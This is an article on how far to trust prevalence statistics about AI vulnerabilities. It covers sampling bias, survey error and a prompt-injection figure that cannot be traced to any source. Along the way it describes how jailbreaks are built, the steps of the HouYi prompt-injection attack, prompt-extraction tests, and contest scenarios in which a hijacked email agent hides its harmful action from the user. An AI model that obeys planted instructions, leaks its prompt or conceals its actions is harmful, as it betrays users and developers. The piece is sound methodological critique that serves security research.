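# How much to trust prevalence statistics about AI system vulnerabilities

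## What a vulnerability prevalence figure claims

Vulnerability prevalence is the share of a defined population of systems that has a given weakness at a given time. Many figures that look like prevalence for AI systems (chatbots, coding assistants, agents that act on a user's behalf) measure something else. Such figures come from security companies that test or survey their customers, bug bounty platforms that pay outside researchers for valid reports and count them, incident databases that record harms, and red teams that attack systems to see how they fail.

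Three typical claims, with invented numbers, are "70% of AI systems are vulnerable", "reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 200% last year" and "8% of attacks succeed". Only the first measures a share of systems; the second measures growth in reports, and the third measures a share of attacks. Reports could triple because systems got worse, but also because more people looked for vulnerabilities or a platform began paying more for them. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security made this point about ordinary software at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known flaws. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system and that its catalogue grows partly because more organisations now report to it.

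The 8% is the share of attacks that succeeded, so it depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. It doesn't show how many systems have the weakness. The figure would be 8% if each of ten systems failed against 8% of attacks, or if one failed against 80% and the other nine never failed.

Four statistical terms help make such claims precise. The target population is the set of systems that a figure is meant to describe, such as every customer-service chatbot that a European bank runs. The sampling frame is the list from which the tested systems are drawn, which might be one security company's clients if the tester has no complete list of the target population. The denominator is whatever the count is divided by, such as systems, customers, programmes, attack goals or attempts. The estimand is the exact quantity that the reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues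 (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate estimands with a medical trial. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be a mistake, however many patients took part, because the two numbers estimate different things. The researchers find that such comparisons are common in AI red teaming, where "attack success rate" refers to several estimands.

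### What counts as vulnerable

Security professionals do not share one definition of "vulnerability". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines it as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, including one that covers weaknesses in procedures and design as well as in code, and another that covers only errors, flaws or mistakes in software. An AI agent that obeys a stranger's email has a vulnerability under the broad definitions but arguably not under the narrow one, since no programmer made a mistake.

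That agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model act against its developer's intent. A user can type it, or an attacker can hide it in a web page, file or email that the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the way agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one combined input. Attackers exploit this by writing data that looks like instructions. A jailbreak is input that makes a model comply with a request its safety rules tell it to refuse. The attacker alters a harmful request, for example by adding an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by encoding it in a format such as Base64.

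Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) observe in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that researchers on language models use "vulnerability" loosely. They describe these weaknesses as insecure features more than bugs, because the models are useful precisely because they follow instructions in plain language. Their formal definition finds a vulnerability wherever an attacker who controls part of the model's input can manipulate its output or change what the agent does next. Read literally, that covers nearly every language model in use. A prevalence figure based on this definition would be close to 100% and would not help identify which systems need attention, so a useful figure has to specify the security or safety requirement that the system broke.

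A prevalence figure also has to separate weaknesses from events. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a hacking competition in which one scenario involves an assistant that sorts a user's email. A fake marketing email contains planted instructions to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

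- The vulnerability is the weakness that lets instructions in an email steer the assistant.
- A successful attack is one occasion on which the planted instructions work, possibly in a laboratory with no real user.
- An exposed system is a deployed assistant that an attacker can reach, in this case by sending it mail.
- An incident is a recorded event in which harm or a breach occurred: a real customer missed a real deadline.

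Counts of these four can move separately. A company that blocks all outside mail removes the exposure and leaves the vulnerability intact.

### A flaw that appears only some of the time

Whether an AI system counts as vulnerable depends on how many tries the tester allows and how many successes the tester requires. Much ordinary software tends to fail the same way on the same input, but language models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found an average success rate of 57%. With 25 attempts at each attack, the rate rose to 80%. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked, on the same models, and many failed the second time. Best-of-K scoring, which requires only one success in K attempts, favours the attacker.

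Their competition shows how far apart the resulting figures can lie. Over three weeks 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 leading models. In most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave the user a final reply that hid it; the rest checked just one of the two. Participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The same data yield all of these percentages:

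| Count | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models that failed at least once | 13 models | 100% |
| Successful attacks on all models | 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
| Successful attacks on all models | 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
| Scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once | 37 scenarios | 35% |
| Successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 attempts | 0.5% |

Gray Swan, the security company that organised the contest, led its announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), with the result in the top row: "No model was immune." This is true, but it is the result that distinguishes least between the models. Successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so almost any model will fail at least once if the contest runs long enough. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5%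 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the 8.5% figure depends on the definition of a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attempts also met the requirement on the final reply. Without that requirement, the success rate would nearly double.

None of the five rows gives the prevalence of prompt injection among deployed AI systems. The organisers tested a chosen set of models in simulated settings, let attackers read the whole preceding conversation, and told them which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

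### What 60 failures in 100 tests can establish

Suppose a security company tests 100 of the 1,000 deployed systems in a target population, choosing ones that were easy to access, and 60 fail. The 60% failure rate describes the 100 systems tested and may not hold for all 1,000.

The company knows that at least 60 systems have the weakness, but it knows nothing about the other 900. Prevalence could be anywhere from 6% (60 in 1,000), if none of those 900 has the weakness, to 96% (960 in 1,000), if all of them do. The evidence fits every value in that range equally well. The range is 90 percentage points wide because the company didn't test 90% of the systems.

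The reasoning comes from work on missing data that economists applied to COVID-19 in 2020. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) calls the prevalence of a new infection "a quintessential missing data problem". Few people had been tested, and those few almost certainly differed from the rest. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated the range of possible infection rates for Illinois, where about 0.5% of the population had been tested by early April. With no information about people who had not been tested, the range spanned more than 99 percentage points.

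They then narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. This was probably true, because testing sites mostly accepted people with symptoms or a known contact. Together with assumptions about test accuracy, it cut the upper limit for Illinois to about 52%. In the AI example, the same assumption would leave a range of 6% to 60%.

This assumption is probably fair for AI systems if owners ask for a test because they suspect trouble. If the owners who agree to testing are the careful ones, the untested systems are likely to be worse, and the range becomes 60% to 96%. The 60 failures are consistent with either case, so readers need to know how the 100 systems came to be tested to judge which is more likely.

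The tests themselves add some doubt, because a working attack is good evidence of a weakness, but a pass shows only that these testers did not get in with these methods. Manski and Molinari had a similar problem with nasal swabs. They treated positive results as correct and assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. If the same proportion of the 40 systems that passed were vulnerable, the full range would shift to 6.4% to 97.6%.

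### Sampling error and bias

A report on those 100 tests might well give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. That interval accounts for sampling error, the chance variation that comes from picking systems at random. It does not account for bias, a systematic difference between the systems tested and the systems the figure describes, and nobody picked the systems in this example at random. Testing more systems chosen the same way narrows the interval without reducing the bias. If testers chose 1,000 systems out of 10,000 for convenience and 600 failed, the interval would shrink to about 57% to 63%, but the range supported by the evidence would still be 6% to 96%.

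This has happened with real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with official vaccination counts. One survey drew on Facebook's active users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a near-complete list of addresses, was off by about 4 points. Both surveys had the same target population, and much of the error came from the sampling frame and from who answered. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine and were badly under-represented in the Facebook survey, whose published weighting did not correct for education.

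Bradley and colleagues split the error of any such estimate into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number sampled. σ is the standard deviation of the trait, or how much members of the population differ in it. ρ is the correlation between having the trait and ending up in the data, and random selection keeps it close to zero. For the 1,000 AI systems, the square root is 3. If the true prevalence is 30%, σ is about 0.46, and a ρ of only 0.22 is enough to produce the observed 60%. For the Facebook survey, Bradley and colleagues calculate that by April 2021 a week's 250,000 responses gave an estimate of vaccination no better than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

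### Four biases in vulnerability counts

Figures compiled from published reports are distorted further between the discovery of a vulnerability and its entry in a database. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written by maintainers of two large vulnerability databases, describes how one researcher went looking for symlink vulnerabilities in August 2008, using rudimentary but effective methods. In a symlink vulnerability, an attacker uses a file that points to another file to make a carelessly written program access the wrong one. That one person's reports produced a marked spike in ten years of data on this type of flaw.

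In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection and related flaws in AI tools, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *The Summer of Johann*. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, the last post in Rehberger's series, lists 29 items. Only two of the titles carry a CVE number, so the surge in a count of posts would be barely visible in a count of CVE numbers in those titles.

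Christey and Martin sort the distortions into four biases. One of these, selection bias, concerns what people choose to examine and which sources a database monitors. Christey (2006) recalled in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"* that browser flaws once seemed to affect only Internet Explorer, until researchers began examining other browsers. Similarly, most of Rehberger's 29 items concern coding tools because he spent the month examining them, so a count by product type would make coding tools look like the whole industry's weak spot.

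Publication bias determines which findings are made public. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks in their competition. All 95 were against the open-weight model Qwen, and none worked against any closed model. They had good safety reasons to withhold the rest, but anyone counting from the public file would find only one vulnerable model.

Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in what counts as one vulnerability. Rehberger lists invisible prompt injection, which uses text that a human reader cannot see, separately for Google Jules, Amp Code and Amazon Q Developer. One database might count these as one flaw and another as three. This choice can change a trend as well as a total. The security blogger jericho pointed out that a single CVE entry may cover 66 or more distinct flaws, and criticized a report by the firm NSS Labs that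 used CVE entries to announce that a five-year decline had ended in 2012. OSVDB, a database that listed flaws individually, already showed a rise from 7,879 in 2009 to 8,835 in 2010.

Measurement bias covers mistakes in verifying a flaw or rating its severity. Christey and Martin mention that vague reports often receive the worst possible severity score because the scorer has no details to justify a lower one. In AI testing, the mistake can come from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems but would, on average, report a 46% attack success rate for one and 60% for the other.

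## Surveys and percentages with no traceable source

Readers can check a figure for these biases only if they know who did the counting and what they counted. One widely repeated claim is that prompt injection appears in 73% of AI systems in live use. The writers who repeat it do not say who ran the tests, which systems were tested or how. Surveys of security staff usually have a known source, but many record what people believe or remember about their systems, which can differ a good deal from the systems' actual state.

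### The trail of the 73% claim

Most versions of the claim credit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community organisation that publishes a ranked list of ten major security risks in applications built on language models. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* and the blog Hive Security all do this. Tiamat's *The 73% Problem* credits the 2026 edition of the list. Elad's *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026* (2026), written for the website SQ Magazine, and the software firm SoftwareSeni both credit the networking company Cisco. Cankurt's *AI Security Statistics 2026* credits SQ Magazine.

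The wording changes along with the credit:

| Writer | Credits | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | OWASP | prompt injection "appears in over 73%" of deployments |
| Prem AI | OWASP | "appears in 73%" |
| Tiamat | OWASP's 2026 list | 73% of systems "are vulnerable" |
| Hive Security | OWASP | 73% "had exploitable prompt injection vulnerabilities" |
| Elad | no one, then Cisco | 73% "showed exposure", then had "weaknesses" |
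| SoftwareSeni | Cisco | 73% had weaknesses, "regardless of model type" |
| Cankurt | SQ Magazine | 73% "showed exposure" |

These wordings could describe different findings. "Exploitable" implies that somebody made an attack work, while "exposure" might mean only that the system reads outside text. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection broadly enough to include accidents. In one of its examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a chatbot to polish a CV. Testers who counted only attacks that stole data would find fewer vulnerable systems than testers who used OWASP's definition.

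None of the credited sources seems to be the origin of the number. The OWASP entry describes nine attack scenarios and seven kinds of defence, but gives no prevalence figure. The 2026 list can't be the origin either, because Tiamat's post is dated March 2026 and OWASP did not publish the list until August. When it came out, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection had kept first place.

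The 73% figure probably didn't come from Cisco either. Elad credits Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, but Cisco's summary of that report describes a survey about companies' plans for AI agents, research on open-weight models and some new security tools, with no audit of deployed systems. The figure is also missing from two press accounts, Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* and SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026*. Their closest statistic comes from red-team tests of eight open-weight models, in which attacks spread over a long conversation succeeded up to 92% of the time. If Cisco had found a flaw in 73% of the live systems it audited, somebody summarising the report would probably have mentioned it.

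In the remaining article, from SQ Magazine, Elad gives the 73% once without a source and once crediting Cisco, then answers a reader's question with "70% to 75%". The reference list names organisations such as Cisco and the OWASP Foundation but gives no titles. The article also reports that layered defences cut an attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%. Someone may have turned that initial share of attacks into a share of systems, though there is no evidence of this.

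The closest match in wording is in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, by the security vendor Obsidian Security, which credits OWASP with the observation that prompt injection turns up "consistently across production AI deployments assessed during security audits". Vectra AI and Prem AI put 73% in front of the phrase "production AI deployments assessed during security audits". Copies of Obsidian's page from April and October 2026 have the sentence without a number. The origin of the 73% is unknown. Someone may have added it to Obsidian's sentence, Obsidian may have deleted it from an earlier version, or all three companies may have copied from another source.

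Repetition has made the gap harder to notice. Cankurt promises to leave out any statistic without a traceable primary source, but includes this one, citing SQ Magazine, and invites readers to cite Cankurt's page. Doing so would add another respectable-looking reference without supplying the missing audit.

Tiamat, which the post describes as an autonomous AI security analyst, uses 73% for three different things: the share of production systems that are vulnerable, the share of enterprises that deploy weak defences, and the share of defences that fail. The post illustrates "the 73% problem" with a table of 287 deployments, of which 242, or 84%, were vulnerable.

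A second number often appears beside the first. Vectra AI, Hive Security and Prem AI all write that only 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences against prompt injection, while Tiamat puts the share at 67%. None of the four gives a source. The consultancy AI Advisory Practice makes a claim similar to the main one, that 74% of enterprise applications had an exploitable flaw "in security review", and also names no study. Without the studies, there is no way to tell whether this figure and the main one are independent, so their similarity can't be treated as confirmation.

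The 73% figure therefore can't be used as evidence of prevalence, although the true share could be close to it under some definition. If the audits took place, they covered only systems whose owners had them audited. As in the earlier example of 100 tested systems, results from such a sample can establish little about the rest.

### What the surveys asked

The best documented current survey is IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute carries out. According to Aona AI's *AI Security Statistics 2026*, the 2025 edition covered 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application. Cankurt reports that in a 2025 survey by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI models, 74% of IT leaders said they had "definitely" experienced an AI-related breach in the past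 year. Cankurt does not give the exact question or the number of people who answered it.

Three later surveys produced even higher figures. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes one by the British standards body BSI. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) covers another, and *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (Intelligibberish, 2026) opens with a third.

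| Survey | Event that respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Ponemon, 2025 | breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | "definitely" an AI-related breach | 74% |
| BSI, October 2026, in Mills | an "AI failure" | about 75% |
| July 2026 survey, in Hale | an AI security "incident or vulnerability" | about 80% |
| February 2026 figure, in Intelligibberish | a "confirmed or suspected" AI agent security incident | 88% |

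IBM's figure ought to be higher than HiddenLayer's, since every organisation in IBM's study had already been breached somehow. One in five organisations in that study reported a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Even if none of them were already counted in IBM's figure, the two groups together would make up about a third of the sample, less than half of HiddenLayer's 74%.

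Much of the gap probably comes from the terms the surveys use. An "AI-related breach" could be a stolen model, a phishing email written by a chatbot, or an employee pasting a contract into ChatGPT. An "AI failure" could arguably include a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, which has nothing to do with security. "Confirmed or suspected" includes false alarms. "Incident or vulnerability" combines events with weaknesses, and almost any system built on a language model has some weakness, so it is surprising that a fifth of respondents to that survey said no.

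Writers who repeat these results often misreport which group a percentage describes. Cankurt writes that 20% of organisations suffered a shadow AI breach, but IBM's figure covers only organisations that had already had some kind of breach. Cankurt also says that 63% of "AI-breached organizations" had no AI governance policy. According to Aona AI, that 63% refers to IBM's whole sample and includes organisations that were still writing a policy.

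The most quoted number from the 2025 study is that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls on their AI systems. That percentage is based on about 78 organisations, or 13% of 600. Mills gives a comparable figure of 92% from the 2026 edition. To judge from either figure whether missing controls cause breaches, a reader would also need the share of organisations without an AI breach that lack the same controls. If that share were 95%, the 97% would be weak evidence of a causal link.

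### Who answers, and what they can know

People who answer a survey may differ from people who ignore it. Suppose a security company emails 10,000 firms, of which 5% have had an AI breach. Breached firms are more interested in the subject, so 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of the others. The company receives 75 replies from breached firms and 475 from the rest, and reports a breach rate of nearly 14%. A survey can also underestimate the rate, because lawyers may tell a breached firm to keep quiet.

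Survey results also depend on who receives the survey. A security vendor that surveys its own customers reaches firms that had a reason to buy security products, and for some of them the reason was a breach. Commercial survey panels avoid that problem, but their members answer questionnaires for a reward, and the survey company often can't verify their job titles.

Some survey respondents cannot know how many AI incidents their company has had. Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* describes a survey in which only 34% said that security teams hear about AI projects before developers start building, and only 53% said that security teams are told before an application goes live. Cankurt cites another survey in which nearly half of organisations could not monitor their AI agents. A security chief at such a company who reports no AI incidents may have missed them, and one who reports several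 may be guessing from the news or counting attacks that a filter blocked.

### False answers about rare events

When a survey asks about a rare event, false yes answers can outnumber true ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 firms had an AI breach in the past year, and all 10 report it. If 3% of the other 990 say yes by mistake, perhaps because they remember an attempted attack or a breach from an earlier year, that adds about 30 false answers. The survey then shows a breach rate of about 4%, four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the yes answers are false.

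The figure would still be too high if some breaches went undetected. If half of the 10 breached firms unknowingly answered no, the survey would still report about 3.5%, and about 86% of the yes answers would be false. This is because far more firms can wrongly say yes than can wrongly say no. The mistakes would cancel out if half of all firms had been breached and 3% of both breached and unbreached firms answered wrongly.

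With no missed breaches, the general formula is:

reported share = p + e(1 − p)

Here p is the true share and e is the share of unaffected firms that answer yes by mistake. If e were 3%, IBM's 13% would imply a true share of about 10%, and one in five yes answers would be false. The same error rate would barely affect HiddenLayer's 74%, where the main doubt is what respondents counted as a breach. Mistaken answers matter more when a survey asks about narrower types of breach. Probably very few firms have had money stolen through prompt injection of an AI agent, so even a 1% error rate could produce more false yes answers than true ones.

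Estimates of financial losses are even less reliable. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley examined surveys of losses to online crime. Respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero, so errors don't cancel. Most people lose nothing, and a handful of large answers supply most of the total. Survey companies rarely verify these answers. Florêncio and Herley show that in a survey of 1,000 people, a single claimed loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

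The title refers to surveys in which men report far more female partners than women report male ones, although the two averages should roughly match in a population with equal numbers of each. A few men who claim very large numbers of partners account for much of the difference. Researchers can check men's answers against women's, but they have no second set of respondents for checking firms' reports of AI breaches.

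### Beliefs, plans and budgets

Some surveys ask only for opinions, but their results still end up as claims about prevalence. In the survey that Kiteworks describes, 76% of respondents named prompt injection as a threat that worried them, and Kiteworks presents it as the "most prevalent threat" organisations face. But people can worry about an attack they have never suffered. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* finds that 92% of security leaders are concerned about the security of AI agents, and that 87% say AI is significantly increasing the number of threats. Both figures are good measures of what security leaders think, although the 87% is easy to mistake for a measurement of attacks.

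Readers can make the same mistake with OWASP's ranking. Aona AI warns that a place on the list is not an incident rate. OWASP's ranking method uses more than incident counts, and it kept prompt injection first in 2026 even though few incidents had been recorded.

Surveys work better when respondents are describing their own job, plans or budget. In July and August 2025, the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 650 chief information security officers in nine countries for Cisco's *Splunk Report* (2026). Nearly all said they were now responsible for AI governance, which they are well placed to know. Cisco's other survey found that 83% of organisations planned to deploy AI agents and only 29% felt ready to do so securely. Those are sound measures of intention and confidence, but it would be a mistake to read the 29% as the share of organisations that are in fact secure. Intelligibberish comes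 close to that mistake in a headline that puts the 29% beside the 88%, as if one survey had measured both.

Spending is easier to check because companies keep accounts. HiddenLayer found in 2025 that 96% of companies were raising their budgets for AI security, and that more than 40% gave it less than a tenth of the total. Adoption is also a good subject for a survey if the right people answer. Managers can list the tools their company has bought, but they may not know what else employees use. Cankurt cites a figure from the research firm Gartner that 57% of employees use personal AI accounts for work. A survey of shadow AI should therefore ask employees, and preferably promise not to share their answers with their managers.

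## Tests, telemetry and scans of deployed AI systems

Testing AI systems directly avoids relying on what their owners remember or believe, but the results still depend on which systems the testers chose, which attacks they tried and what they counted as a success. Researchers who pick applications by hand usually can't say what larger population those applications represent. A security company that monitors its customers at least has a list of them, and someone who scans the internet can start from a complete list of addresses.

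### Applications picked by hand

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports a widely quoted test of 36 live applications built on language models. An automated attack called HouYi worked against 31 of them, or 86%.

All 36 came from SuperTools, an online directory of popular AI tools. The researchers began with two from each of five categories, such as chatbots and writing assistants, then added 26 more that were available without a waiting list and actually used a language model. This was a reasonable way to find targets, but it did not produce a random sample. For example, a public directory leaves out the assistants that companies build for their own staff.

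HouYi first queries an application to work out what it does. It then builds an input from three parts: an ordinary-looking request, a separator that makes the model treat the next words as a new task, and the attacker's command. The separator can be as simple as a switch from English to German. If the attack fails, HouYi changes the first two parts and tries again.

The researchers tried five commands on each application. These told it to reveal its hidden instructions, write a sorting program, add "Pwned!!" to its reply, write a spam email, or persuade users to give their ages. They ran each command five times, checked the results by hand, and counted an application as vulnerable if any command worked even once. This low threshold made little difference here, because 27 of the 31 vulnerable applications obeyed every command that applied to them on all five tries.

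The choice of attack mattered much more. In a pilot study on the first ten applications, Liu and colleagues used older prompt injection methods and had partial success on only two. Only five of all 36 applications resisted the HouYi attack, so at least five of those ten must have been vulnerable to it. A tester who knew only the older methods would have reported a rate of at most 20% for the ten, when the true rate was at least 50%.

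The 95% confidence interval for 31 out of 36 (86%) is about 71% to 94%, and it accounts only for sampling error. The result may also be out of date. Liu and colleagues warned that some of their attacks might stop working as developers added defences and changed models. Three years later, Wondrasek (2026), in *The 50 Percent Success Rate*, still used the 86% figure as evidence about most deployed AI systems.

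### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

Wondrasek also cites a newer figure from the security company Siemba, whose testers reported in early 2026 that one in three AI applications had "directly exploitable" vulnerabilities. Wondrasek says this means the testers extracted the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) without advanced techniques, but doesn't say how many applications they tested.

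Siemba and the HouYi study counted different things, but the article presents their results and the untraceable 73% claim as the same conclusion reached by different methods. Only 13 of the 36 applications in the HouYi study revealed what appeared to be their system prompt, so Siemba's definition would have reduced that study's figure from 86% to 36%.

That is close to one in three, but other tests of prompt extraction have produced much higher rates. *PLeak* (2024) introduced an automated attack and tried it on 50 applications on Poe, a chatbot-sharing platform. Yang, Zeng and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), attacking 1,200 applications on six platforms, including Poe and OpenAI's GPT Store.

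| Test | Applications | What counted as extraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 36 from one directory | prompt revealed at least once in five tries | 36% |
| *PLeak*, 2024 | 50 on Poe | exact copy of the prompt | 68% |
| Siemba, 2026, in Wondrasek | number not given | prompt extracted without advanced techniques | about 33% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 on six platforms | developer confirmed it, or the same content appeared in at least 7 of 10 tries | 89% |

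Yang and colleagues had the best-defined population. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms, spread across levels of popularity, functions and categories. The rates for individual platforms ranged only from 81% to 93.5%, so if each group of 200 represents its platform, the share of leaking applications across all six platforms must also lie in that range. The overall 89% is not that share, because they took 200 applications from each platform regardless of its size. The share could be quite different for applications that companies build elsewhere, which may be one reason Siemba's figure is lower.

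There are good reasons to treat a leak as a vulnerability. Every leaked prompt in the 2026 study contained enough of the application's logic for a competitor to copy it. Liu and colleagues used the leaked prompt of Writesonic, a writing assistant, to build an imitation that gave strikingly similar answers. A leak can also help with a later attack. Yang and colleagues mention a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf that let attackers use details from a leaked prompt to steal configuration files. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

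The main argument against counting leaked system prompts as vulnerabilities comes from Siemba's own advice, which Wondrasek quotes: "System prompts are not security controls." If a developer has put nothing secret in the prompt and relies on other protections, a stranger who reads it has not broken into anything. In the 2026 study, only about 1.6% of the leaking applications revealed secrets that would give an attacker direct access, such as API keys, which let software use a service at the owner's expense.

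Yang and colleagues also found that about 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. The same 1,200 tests therefore support three very different figures:

- 89% of applications leaked their system prompt.
- About 46% leaked it despite an instruction to keep it secret.
- About 1.4% leaked access secrets.

The 46% figure best fits a definition of vulnerability as a weakness that lets someone break a stated requirement. Siemba's figure of one in three is a plausible rate of prompt leakage among the applications it tested, but "directly exploitable" is a misleading label for it, because readers would probably take that phrase to mean something closer to the last figure.

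### Penetration tests for paying clients

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and some testing firms publish totals. BreachLock (2026) announced that 100% of the AI applications it tested had vulnerabilities of the kinds on OWASP's top ten list for language models. The announcement also mentions 4,970 penetration tests, but that total includes tests of other systems, so it isn't the denominator of the 100%. Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) reports that 28% had prompt injection, which is more informative than the 100% figure.

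Kroll's *AI Security Testing*, a summary of eight months of tests, reports prompt injection in 92% of assessments "with LLM findings". That figure excludes assessments in which testers found no LLM weaknesses. If Kroll had carried out 100 assessments and 50 had LLM findings, 46 would have involved prompt injection, or 46% of all assessments.

Kroll's figure is probably so much higher than BreachLock's because the two firms tested different kinds of systems or defined prompt injection differently. The denominator doesn't explain the gap, since every AI application in BreachLock's data had a finding and Kroll's method would still give 28%.

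Other figures count individual vulnerabilities. Cobalt, another testing firm, reports that 32% of AI vulnerabilities were high risk. That percentage counts an application with 20 vulnerabilities 20 times and leaves out applications with none, so it doesn't measure how many applications have a serious problem.

Comparisons within one firm's data are more useful. According to Shadow AI Watch, half of the AI penetration tests that the security firm CyberCX ran in 2025 found a severe weakness, compared with 26% of its web application tests. CyberCX presumably rated severity in much the same way for both, so this is reasonable evidence that its clients' AI systems were less secure than their web applications. Some of the gap could still come from clients who routinely test every web application but test an AI system only when it worries them.

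### Telemetry from a security company's customers

Some security companies collect telemetry, which is data their products automatically send back from customers' systems, so they don't need to arrange tests. Orca Security sells software that monitors companies' cloud accounts. Its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) analysed telemetry from more than 1,200 customer organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

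Orca found that 81% of organisations with AI packages had at least one with a known vulnerability, up from 62% in its 2024 report. A package is ready-made code that programmers add to their own software. Orca's list of AI packages includes Pillow, which handles images, and numpy, which does calculations on large tables of numbers. Plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses them. The most common flaw, present at 73% of AI adopters, was in Pillow. An organisation might therefore count towards the 81% because of an old image library.

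A vulnerable package is a real weakness, but often an attacker can't reach the faulty code or the application never uses it. The 81% also doesn't measure prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a company could update every package and still have a chatbot that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

Other figures in the report count alerts instead of organisations. Orca found that 50.1% of alerts about vulnerable AI packages concerned a flaw with a public exploit, meaning published code or instructions for attacking it, up from 0.2% in 2024. Orca describes this as half of all AI vulnerabilities becoming "actively exploitable", but the figure is a share of alerts, not of vulnerabilities.

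Suppose there are ten flaws. Nine produce 10 alerts each, and the tenth, in a very common package, produces 90. If someone publishes an exploit for only the tenth flaw, half of all alerts will be for a flaw with a published exploit, even though only one flaw in ten has one. A handful of flaws in packages like Pillow could have caused much of the 250-fold increase.

Orca also reports that customers have left 99.9% of fixable alerts unpatched. Of the 104,390 alerts that customers "could" close today, 104,284 are open. If an alert drops out of the data once a customer installs the fix, nearly all the remaining alerts will be open no matter how quickly customers work. A better measure would follow every alert from the day it appeared and record how many customers had fixed the problem within 30 or 90 days.

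The unit is clearer in Orca's figures on API keys. It found that 40% of organisations using Anthropic's software kit kept at least one key in an insecure place, up from 13% in 2024. This is a well-defined weakness that can lead directly to theft. However, a measure based on "at least one" rises as organisations acquire more keys. If each key has a 1% chance of ending up in the wrong place, the share of organisations with at least one misplaced key is:

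share = 1 − 0.99^k

Here k is the number of keys in each organisation. The share is 13% with 14 keys and 40% with 51. The whole increase could have happened without anyone becoming more careless. More misplaced keys still give thieves more opportunities, but better training would not be the obvious remedy.

Several of Orca's other figures describe settings. For example, it reports that 57% of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, had not configured guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model. Those organisations may use another supplier's filters. The sample may also be small. Orca counted 786 Bedrock agents, with an average of about 15 for each organisation that uses Bedrock, which implies about 52 organisations. If so, the 57% represents about 30 organisations.

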